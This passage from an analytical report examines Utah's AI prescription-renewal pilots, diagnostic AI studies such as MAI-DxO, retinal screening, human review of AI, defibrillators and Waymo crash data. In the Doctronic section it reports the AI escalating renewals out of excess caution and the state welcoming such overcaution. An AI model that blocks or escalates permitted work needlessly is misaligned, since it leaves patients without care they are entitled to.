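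### What 250 clean cases can prove

Suppose that doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that 95% confidence does not rule out, which is approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*

For 250 cases this is 1.2%. A service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year at that rate would make 1,200 serious errors. The last column below shows how easily a system that makes a serious error once in every 1,000 renewals would pass:

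| Cases without a serious error | True rate could still be as high as | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Almost zero |

The first phase can therefore expose a bad system but can't show that a system is very safe. The second phase adds much more evidence, but patients then receive medicines before a doctor has reviewed the prescriptions. This may be a reasonable trade if the reviews happen quickly. A doctor who finds a mistake after a week can still stop the patient from taking most of a 30-day supply, but can't prevent harm that comes in the first few days.

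These limits also assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the 250 cases with no serious errors found count as only 125, and the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 2.4%.

Pooling the medicines also weakens the original test. If only ten of the 250 renewals were for blood thinners, the error rate for those drugs could still be as high as 26% even if all ten were correct. Utah's new rule largely fixes this if the medicines in each group carry similar risks.

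Changes to the system create a further problem. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now escalates out of excess caution. That could help patients, but the earlier cases would then be evidence about a different version. A sensible rule would restart the count, at least partly, after any change that makes the AI approve more. The state is not pressing for such a change. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's data sheet, which describes overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

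In the third phase, the monthly samples will miss most individual errors, so they are useful mainly for noticing that something has changed. Doctronic plans to have another AI model review every conversation, which could catch more errors, though it may miss the same things as the first model.

### When the doctor and the AI are both wrong

A high rate of agreement shows that the AI behaves like the doctors who reviewed it. Suppose the AI agrees with those doctors in 95% of cases, and the doctors are wrong in 5%. The AI's error rate could then be anywhere from 0%, if it is right in every disagreement, to 10%, if the doctors are right in every disagreement and the AI shares all their mistakes.

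The doctors and the AI are likely to make some of the same mistakes because the doctors judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention that her kidneys are failing, the AI may approve a drug that is no longer safe for her, and the doctor, who has the same information, may agree. The most useful reviews were perhaps those in which doctors asked for laboratory results, even though the pilot counts these requests as disagreement. Seeing the AI's recommendation first may also make a doctor more inclined to accept it.

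Under an agreement target, an AI also scores lower when it correctly disagrees with its reviewers. In an earlier company study of urgent care, experts judged Doctronic's diagnosis superior in 36.1% of the cases where it differed from the clinician's. The state could learn more by counting how many patients had a bleed, a fall or an emergency visit after their renewals, and comparing them with similar patients whose own doctors renewed the same drugs.

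### Nolla's acne prescriptions

A prescription renewal relies on a doctor who has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. In October 2026 Nolla Health announced a pilot in which an AI does both for adults with acne. Patients answer questions and scan their faces, and the system picks from treatment plans approved in advance. Nolla says this is the first US pilot in which a state lets AI issue initial prescriptions.

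The pilot has three stages, as the state's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe them:

- **Before effect.** Two Utah-licensed doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the pharmacy receives it.
- **After effect.** The AI issues prescriptions and doctors review them weekly. To get here, it needs at least 95% agreement with doctors and must not have missed any of the "hard stops", which are conditions that rule a patient out.
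- **By sample.** Doctors review at least 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every reported side effect or clinical disagreement.

Sources differ on how many patients the pilot covers. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the company says that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second "up to 500". ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) says that the second stage covers a further 500 patients and that doctors review its prescriptions daily. The state's page gives no patient limits, but it requires the AI to be proven across "hundreds of cases" before leaving the first stage. That would be hard with 100 patients unless many of them got several prescriptions.

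If the first stage does end at 100 cases, its results will prove little. Even if reviewers found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be 3%. An AI that agreed with doctors in exactly 95 of the 100 cases could have a true agreement rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The result also depends on how the state counts agreement, since Doctronic's AI would fail a 95% test if only the first doctor's opinion counted but pass if either doctor's approval were enough.

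A small trial is easier to defend for acne treatments than for blood thinners because the likely harm is much milder. Nolla's AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Any severe side effect must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every prescription. That last rule is one of the best parts of the design because it makes removing doctors' approval reversible.

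### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

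The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was already operating safely because a doctor was still approving every renewal. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and noted that the board's role is advisory.

This reply answered the objection to the first phase but not to the later ones. The board worried about renewals without a doctor's judgment, which the pilot would allow if it succeeded. The state could easily have consulted the board before launch, and has since set up a joint working group with it.

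Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, raised different concerns in a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary in March. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises them: there was little evidence on the system's performance before launch, there was no plan for independent evaluation or published results, and it was unclear who would be responsible for errors, since Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability. Mello also noted that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for visits, where they may find other health problems. Some patients could miss those visits if an AI renews their prescriptions, even if it always renews the right drug.

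Utah acted on several of these points. It published results, arranged an outside evaluation, and later listed Mello among its advisers on AI in health care. It also proposed deleting Doctronic's statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and lifting a cap on damages that could be as low as $200.

TechTarget reports that Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor expands an accepted system with less scrutiny than it first faced. Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs, and the state has told the board that it has about 40 new proposals for health pilots. So far, each company has needed a separate agreement with its own conditions, which provides some protection.

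### What the AI can't see

In May the state considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain patients' medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Surescripts shows the system which drugs a patient has collected, but not her blood tests, her blood pressure, or a hospital's note that she should stop taking one of those drugs. It also acknowledges that such information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

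The office compared three options. Under the strictest, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. Under the middle option, Doctronic would recommend one of these steps and ask patients who declined why. The third was to change nothing. The office chose the middle option, partly because 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and may have no usable record.

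That figure makes the strict option look harsher than it was. A patient with no record could still have qualified by accepting the free appointment, so the rule would have excluded only people who declined it or couldn't attend. The office would have had a better case for the middle option if it had known how many people the strict option would have excluded.

The office also argued that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which records matter most. But the same memorandum lists kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also calls for current laboratory results before the system renews blood thinners, and for a doctor's visit after about 90 days. These conditions are sensible, but they suggest the original list was less cautious than the office believed. The state has since removed two drugs, one of them the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

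### Whose name is on the prescription

Every AI prescription in the pilots carries a licensed doctor's name, even in the later phases, when that doctor may never have seen the request. The name therefore reveals as little about who judged the case as the signatures on Cigna's refusals did. Utah says naming a doctor keeps an accountable professional behind each order, but in the Doctronic agreement the state also promises not to enforce certain conduct rules against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, and the state requires the companies to have insurance or set money aside.

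It is also unclear whether Utah had the power to permit this. States license doctors, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic regards its AI as practising medicine, which would put it under state authority. Its executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Some experts believe the system falls under the FDA's authority.

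Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state sandbox can waive state requirements but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device, and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all. Utah says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The legal question is still open, however, and a later administration could take a different view.

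### Compared with a late renewal, or none

Many patients don't have a doctor with their full record and time to think, which is what most objections to the pilot compare the AI with. All but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least some areas, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Even patients with a doctor may get less attention than the board's letter implies. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, renewals in ordinary practice often go through a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with limited review. An AI that asks every patient about side effects and other drugs might be more thorough.

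Without an AI renewal, someone whose blood pressure pills have run out may go untreated for a time. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. But his figure includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a faster renewal doesn't make the medicine cheaper.

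The argument can succeed even if the AI makes more mistakes than a careful doctor. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, doctors would wrongly renew four prescriptions and the AI would wrongly renew 12. If 100 of those patients would otherwise have run out of medicine, the AI prevents 100 gaps in treatment but makes eight more errors than doctors would. It does more good than harm unless a wrong renewal is more than 12.5 times as harmful as a gap. If only five patients would have run out, because most patients' doctors would have renewed in time, the AI probably does more harm than good.

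The case for the pilot depends on who uses it, and the state doesn't know that yet. About three months after launch, the state had anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, but no robust evidence of benefit. It had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Doctronic could start measuring the benefit immediately by asking each patient what they would have done without the service.

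Utah pharmacists can also give an emergency refill to patients who run out, without the prescriber's authorisation, if the patient is already taking the medicine and it is non-controlled and on file at the pharmacy. The refill can cover 30 days or the amount last dispensed. The state cites this rule as a precedent for renewing prescriptions with limited information. The rule also somewhat weakens the access argument for AI renewals, because a month's supply gives a patient time to see a doctor, though perhaps not enough if the wait is three months.

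Waiting for a doctor's approval does little harm while the patient still has pills. Patients could report how many they have left. A patient with two weeks' supply could wait a day for a doctor to approve the renewal, while one who had run out could get a short supply from the AI immediately, and a doctor would review that prescription before the next one. Doctors would still approve most renewals in advance, and the AI would act alone mainly when waiting would harm the patient.

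## Medical diagnosis by AI alone and with a doctor

Utah's pilots treat a doctor's approval as a safeguard that an AI can eventually do without. Some supporters of wide use argue that the safeguard can do harm, because a doctor who can overrule a more accurate AI will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. This argument holds only if the AI is in fact more accurate and doctors overrule it wrongly more often than they correct it.

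Much of the recent evidence on accuracy comes from Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Microsoft published a study of it in *Science* in October 2026, along with the announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

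### How the simulated cases worked

The 304 hard cases were real patients whose diagnoses had puzzled their doctors enough for the *New England Journal of Medicine* to write them up. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned these articles into a kind of game. The player, who can be a doctor or an AI, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and too little oxygen in his blood. The player can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

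A second AI model has the full case file and reveals a finding only if the player asks for it specifically. If the player orders a test that the real patient never had, this model makes up a plausible result, since answering "not available" would hint that the test was not useful. A third model scores the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A four or a five counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's physicians also scored 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five, usually because its score was too strict.

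MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, another picks tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth watches costs, and a fifth checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model on its own focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered tests including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests. MAI-DxO asked early on whether the patient had drunk hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

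Much of the diagnostic ability comes from the underlying model, though. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases without MAI-DxO, which added only about four points. MAI-DxO added far more to GPT-5.5, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases, it made almost no difference to either model. A hospital that pays for an ordinary commercial model may already have most of the diagnostic ability Microsoft tested.

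### What the simulation leaves out

The doctors were generalists working alone. The 2025 version had 21 of them, 17 from primary care, and they spent about 12 minutes on each case. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that specialists working together would be harder to beat. That's a fair objection for a patient in a large teaching hospital. It matters less in a small town where a generalist is the only doctor available, because the most important comparison for a patient there is between the AI and that doctor.

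A more serious gap is that every patient in the hard set was ill. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that, without healthy patients or harmless conditions, they could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease that isn't there. If 10,000 people see a doctor about headaches and ten have a brain tumour, an AI that suspects a tumour in all ten and in 5% of the others raises about 500 false alarms. It would still get a perfect score on a test that included only the ten.

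The game also gives clear, consistent answers, whereas real patients forget things, understate how much they drink, or describe the same pain differently from one day to the next. Nori and colleagues counted the price of each test but not its risks, discomfort or waiting time.

In another study, based on records from a real emergency department, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and physicians did so in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The AI's lead was much smaller than in Microsoft's simulation, but this model was also older. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) adds that the model worked from text alone, while a doctor in the room can also see that a patient is grey and sweating.

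Microsoft plans a trial with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will talk to MAI-DxO while getting their usual care, and researchers will compare its assessments with the doctors'. This should produce the first false alarm rate for MAI-DxO. The trial won't show whether patients do better when the AI decides, because their own doctors will still be treating them.

The first half of the accuracy argument is therefore fairly well supported for a generalist working alone from a written record. It is plausible but still unproven for everyday medicine.

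### A retinal scan with no doctor

One narrow kind of AI has diagnosed patients without a doctor for eight years. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy. This damage to the back of the eye can blind people with diabetes, and it often begins before they notice anything wrong. The system is a specialised image-recognition model and can't diagnose anything else.

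A clinic worker photographs both eyes. If the software finds more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye doctor. If it doesn't, the patient comes back in a year. If the photographs are too poor for any result, the patient needs another photograph or an ordinary eye examination.

Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, ran the trial behind the authorisation with colleagues. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites and could analyse results for 819. A specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images, judged that 198 of the 819 had more than mild retinopathy. The software caught 173 of these cases (87%) and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 people (90%) and referred 65 to an eye doctor unnecessarily.

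An eye doctor examines only the people the software refers, so a false alarm means a trip and some worry, and nobody has eye surgery based on the software's result alone. No doctor examines the 25 people it wrongly cleared. Finding them would have meant examining all 581 people with a negative result, or about 23 for each missed case. Skipping those exams is reasonable because retinopathy usually advances slowly and next year's scan offers another chance to catch it, but the same reasoning would be reckless for a suspected stroke.

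The more important comparison is with having no examination. In a 2024 trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues offered the AI scan to young people with diabetes during a clinic visit, and all of them completed it. In a second group, which the clinic referred to an eye doctor as usual, only 22% had an examination within six months. So out of 100 young people with retinopathy, the scan might detect about 87, while referral would detect only 22 even if the eye doctors missed no cases. This is a rough estimate, since the 87% detection rate comes from adults.

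The trial also showed that patients can miss the human check when it requires a second appointment. Nine of the 25 young people whose AI result was abnormal did not go on to see an eye doctor.

The company accepts liability for the software's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance, while the clinic remains responsible for choosing suitable patients and arranging follow-up. This assigns responsibility more clearly than Utah's pilots, which can put the name of a doctor who never saw the case on an AI's prescription. Liability also gives the company a financial reason to care about the 25 missed cases.

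### Does a doctor's check help?

The older experiments are mostly discouraging. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. In fact the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made some wrong. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time, and inexperienced ones 80%. When it was wrong, the figures dropped to 46% and 20%.

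The experienced radiologists therefore had a catch rate of 46% and a wrong-reversal rate of 18%. With those rates, their check reduces errors only if the AI is wrong in more than about 28% of cases. For the inexperienced radiologists the threshold is about 50%, and few hospitals would buy an AI with that error rate. Some of the mistakes were probably minor, though, such as choosing the neighbouring category.

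As an illustration, doctors might review 100 diagnoses from an AI that is right 80% of the time, as MAI-DxO was on the emergency cases. If they corrected and introduced errors at the same rates as the experienced radiologists, they would fix nine of the AI's 20 errors but change 14 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones. That would leave 25 errors instead of 20, so the accuracy argument would be correct.

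In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 90%. The doctors had no training with GPT-4, and one explanation for their lower scores is that many treated it like a search engine instead of giving it the whole case. Others may have seen a good answer and preferred their own.

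A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and other fields. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was small but not trivial, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. Combining the two tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no clear difference.

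This pattern is a problem for requiring a human check on a highly accurate AI. A person who knows less than the AI about a type of case will usually also be worse at judging when the AI is wrong. However, nearly all of these experiments let people look at everything and decide freely, and there are other ways to use a doctor.

### What newer trials found

Doctors and AI can also swap roles, with the AI reviewing the doctor's work. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on almost 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians made every decision, but for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians, a language model read their notes in the background and raised an alert if something looked wrong. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others, although patients' reports of how they felt did not clearly differ between the groups.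 The arrangement draws on the strengths of both, since software doesn't tire after hundreds of files and the clinician can still examine the patient. The trial had no group in which the model decided alone, so it can't show whether the clinician was needed.

Schaekermann (2026) announced in October, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*, that Google had tested a conversational system called AMIE in a real primary care clinic. AMIE took medical histories from 98 patients while physicians watched every chat. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a chat on the safety grounds agreed in advance, but they corrected or added to up to six chats. With no safety stops in 98 chats, the true rate of serious problems could still be as high as about 3%. Watching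 every chat also saves doctors no time, and the study shows little about how AMIE would perform with lighter supervision.

The best evidence on dividing work between AI and doctors comes from breast screening. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI, with more than 100,000 women, instead used an AI to score each scan for risk. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks on the image. Screening with the AI found 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Final results in January 2026 showed that cancers appearing between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with the AI (1.55 per 1,000 women) than with two radiologists and no AI (1.76 per 1,000).

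MASAI kept one human reader even for the low-risk scans. Dropping that reader is the obvious next step, and an earlier Swedish study suggests it might be safe. In that 2023 study, by Karin Dembrower and colleagues, an AI and two radiologists assessed mammograms from about 55,000 women. Scans flagged by the two radiologists led to 250 cancer diagnoses, and scans flagged by the AI led to 246. One radiologist plus the AI did better than either, with 261. Radiologists discussed every flagged scan before recalling anyone, so even "AI alone" meant that the AI cleared women without human review but radiologists decided whom to recall, much as in retinal screening.

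Since 2022, an AI system called ChestLink has been certified in Europe to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist reading them, provided it classifies them as normal.

### When two heads are better

A doctor and an AI together can only be more accurate than either alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a doctor in 800, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 720 cases, only the AI is right in 180, only the doctor is right in 80, and both are wrong in 20. Someone who always knew which one to believe would get 980 right. If instead the doctor is wrong in every case where the AI is wrong, the best possible score is the AI's own 900, and adding the doctor can lower that score but not raise it.

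Even if the doctor's errors are unrelated to the AI's, reaching 980 correct diagnoses is hard. The AI is right in 69% of the 260 cases where they disagree. A doctor who sides with herself by default will therefore do worse than the AI alone, and one who always sides with the AI will do no better than it. To improve on the AI, she needs some way to recognize the 80 cases in which she is right and it is wrong.

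The AI's own confidence can be that sign. In this made-up example, an AI sorts 1,000 scans by how sure it is:

| AI's confidence | Scans | AI would get right | Doctor would get right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 686 | 644 | AI |
| Medium | 200 | 170 | 170 | AI |
| Low | 100 | 60 | 80 | Doctor |
| All | 1,000 | 916 | 894 | 936 right in total |

Whether a doctor reduces the AI's errors depends on which cases she reads. On 1,000 scans, the AI alone makes 84 errors and the doctor alone makes 106. Dividing the scans between them reduces the total to 64, with the doctor reading only a tenth of them. If she reviewed all of the AI's answers, caught 30% of its errors and changed 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, the total would be 105.

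This works only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If it sent the doctor 100 scans at random, the total would be about 86 errors, slightly more than if the AI decided alone. Language models have a poor reputation for judging their own certainty. M3 Global Research describes a 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, who found that models tend to settle on one diagnosis too early when several are possible, and concluded that they aren't ready to decide alone. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should measure this on its own patients. One simple test is to ask the model about the same case several times. If its answer keeps changing, a doctor should review the case.

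The doctor also has to do better than the AI on the cases she receives, and people often assume that she does. If a blurred image confuses the AI, it will probably confuse her too. She does best when she can get new information, such as from a second scan or a conversation with the patient.

How many cases to send her depends on the stakes. It is worth paying for her time on a case if

(*a* − *d*) × *H* > *C*

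where *a* is the AI's chance of being wrong, *d* is the doctor's, *H* is the harm of an error and *C* is the cost of her reading. In the low-confidence group the difference is 20 percentage points, so a $50 reading is worthwhile if an error does more than $250 of harm. In the high-confidence group she is more likely to be wrong than the AI, so her decision would do harm even if her time were free.

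A hospital that can't trust the AI's confidence can instead have a doctor read each scan without seeing the AI's answer, then send only the scans on which they disagree to a second doctor. This costs more, but it keeps the two opinions separate.

### Unusual patients, new clinics and fading skills

An AI that is very accurate on average can still be inaccurate for a small group of patients. If it is right for 60% of a group that makes up 2% of patients and for 95% of other patients, its overall accuracy is still 94.3%, and nobody would notice the problem from that figure. Doctors are also less accurate on conditions they rarely see, and the Microsoft results favour the AI on rare diseases. The harder case is a patient who has a common disease but whose body differs from those in the training images. Testing the AI on each group separately would help, as long as the hospital has enough patients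 in the group to measure its accuracy.

Performance can also change when a system moves to a new place. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google reported on another retinal screening system at clinics in Thailand, where nurses often took the photographs in poorly darkened rooms. The system rejected 21% of the images, whereas the software in Abràmoff's trial gave a result for 96% of participants. Rejecting a bad image is the safe choice, but some of the Thai patients then had to travel to another hospital. A doctor who approves each result might not notice a slow decline in accuracy. A better safeguard is to have specialists reread a random sample of scans every month, including some the AI cleared.

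Patients may reasonably object that nobody asked them whether an AI should read their scans. A clinic can tell them beforehand, give them the error rates of both the AI and the doctors, and let them choose a doctor instead. This would tell them more than they usually learn, since few patients now know their own doctor's error rate. But they would have little real choice if they had to wait nine months for a doctor.

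Doctors worry most about losing their skills, and there is some evidence that this happens. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, which look for growths that may turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI that points out growths, the doctors found at least one in 28% of patients. A few months later, they found at least one in 22% of the patients they examined without the AI. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

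If the effect is real, it weakens the case for human review over time, because reviewers gradually lose the skill that made their review useful. Sorting cases by the AI's confidence could make this worse by leaving doctors only the unusual ones, because trainees learn what normal looks like from thousands of easy cases. Hospitals could set aside some cases for doctors to read unaided, as pilots practise flying by hand. If the AI is more accurate than the doctors, patients in those cases would get slightly worse care, unless the AI read their scans afterwards and caught what the doctor missed.

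### Choosing a treatment

Accuracy is a good reason to let an AI diagnose a disease, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the treatment, because that choice often has no single right answer. Two men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer can sensibly make opposite choices. One may want it removed, even at some risk of incontinence, while the other prefers regular tests so he can keep living as he does now for as long as possible.

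The evidence is also weaker for treatment. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that doctors still wrote better treatment plans than AMIE.

An AI may still be good at finding out what matters to a patient. She can tell it that she is terrified of surgery, and it may give her more time to talk than a busy surgeon would. Doctors also misjudge what their patients want, or steer them towards the operation they perform. So the patient's values are a reason for her to make the choice herself, rather than proof that a doctor must make it. A person or an AI should first explain the options well, and she should be able to ask for a doctor's help.

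## Driverless cars and automatic defibrillators

Automatic defibrillators and driverless cars already make decisions about human lives too fast for anyone to approve them. Someone whose heart stops in a railway station has minutes to be treated, and a driver may have a second to react when a child runs into the road. People can only study the record afterwards, then change the machine or withdraw it.

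### The box on the station wall

An automated external defibrillator (AED) treats people whose hearts have suddenly stopped pumping. A bystander sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and software classifies the heart's rhythm within seconds, traditionally using fixed rules. If a shock could help, the AED charges and tells everyone to stand clear. On most models, the bystander then presses a button to give the shock, while fully automatic models give it after a warning.

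The bystander presses the AED's shock button once nobody is touching the patient. This doesn't check the diagnosis, since she usually can't see or interpret the heart rhythm. She can refuse to press the button, but she can't make the AED shock a rhythm it has classified as unsuitable for a shock. Unlike with Cigna's refusals, nobody pretends that she judged the case.

In 1997 Richard Kerber and colleagues set performance goals for the American Heart Association, which manufacturers still use:

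| Heart rhythm | Right response | Minimum share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | Shock | Over 90% |
| Rapid ventricular tachycardia (the heart beats too fast to pump well) | Shock | Over 75% |
| Normal rhythm | No shock | Over 99% |
| Flat line, and most other rhythms that a shock won't help | No shock | Over 95% |

Manufacturers test defibrillator software on heart recordings that experts have already classified, including at least 200 of ventricular fibrillation. The strictest goal is meant to protect people with a normal rhythm, because a shock could harm them most.

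A 90% goal saves more lives than waiting for a better reading would. In a study of cardiac arrests in casinos, Terence Valenzuela and colleagues (2000) found that 74% of patients survived if they got their first shock within three minutes, and 49% if it came later. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients would survive an immediate shock, and that eight fewer survive for each minute of delay. An AED that detects 90% of the cases would save 54 people, even if everyone it misses dies, while a doctor on a video link who recognises every case but takes two minutes would save 44.

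Hardly anyone objects to this arrangement, because the patient will almost certainly die without help and the machine acts only for the patient's benefit. The patient can't be asked for consent, so the law generally presumes it, unless the patient has refused resuscitation in advance. An AED can't detect such a refusal, but a relative might know of it and can stop the rescue.

AEDs store the heart rhythm and their response to it, so hospitals can review both later. The US Food and Drug Administration received about 72,000 reports of AED failures between 2005 and 2014, and it tightened its approval rules in 2015. It did not require a person to confirm each shock, which would not have helped when a device failed to switch on.

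### What the car decides and what remote staff do

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The software uses learned models to recognise other road users and predict their movements, and it decides when to steer, brake or wait. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 36 metres in two seconds, so a remote worker who needed two seconds to understand a video feed would be too late to prevent most collisions.

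Waymo's remote staff don't normally drive the cars. When a car meets something confusing, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, it can send a question to a person, who supplies information or suggests a route. Waymo has said since 2024 that the car stays in control throughout and doesn't rely solely on the answer. The usual roles are reversed, since a human advises and the machine decides. But if a remote worker wrongly tells the car that a school bus's lights are off, the car may drive past children it would otherwise have waited for.

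Putting a supervisor in the car is less of a safeguard than it seems. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, while the driver was looking at a phone. People's attention drifts when they watch a machine that almost never needs help, because the task is monotonous.

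### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers that covers 271.3 million miles without a driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and counts every Waymo crash regardless of fault. The table shows crashes in which anyone was hurt:

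| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
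| All types, including some not shown | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Chance can't explain a gap that large. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is about 79% to 85%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95%, but the interval is wider, roughly 85% to 99%, because Waymo had only about three such crashes where 58 would be expected.

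The company has an interest in these results, so an independent study matters. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) conducted one, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. They read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

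Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance. The evidence is weakest for crashes with cyclists. Waymo had three, which put its rate 19% above the human one, but the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to more than three times as high. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes across every company that files reports, and its results are consistent with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fall the most.

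### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo assumes that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of crashes not reported to police and gives more weight to the crowded streets where its taxis spend most of their time. The IIHS figure includes only reported crashes and covers a wider region, including Oakland.

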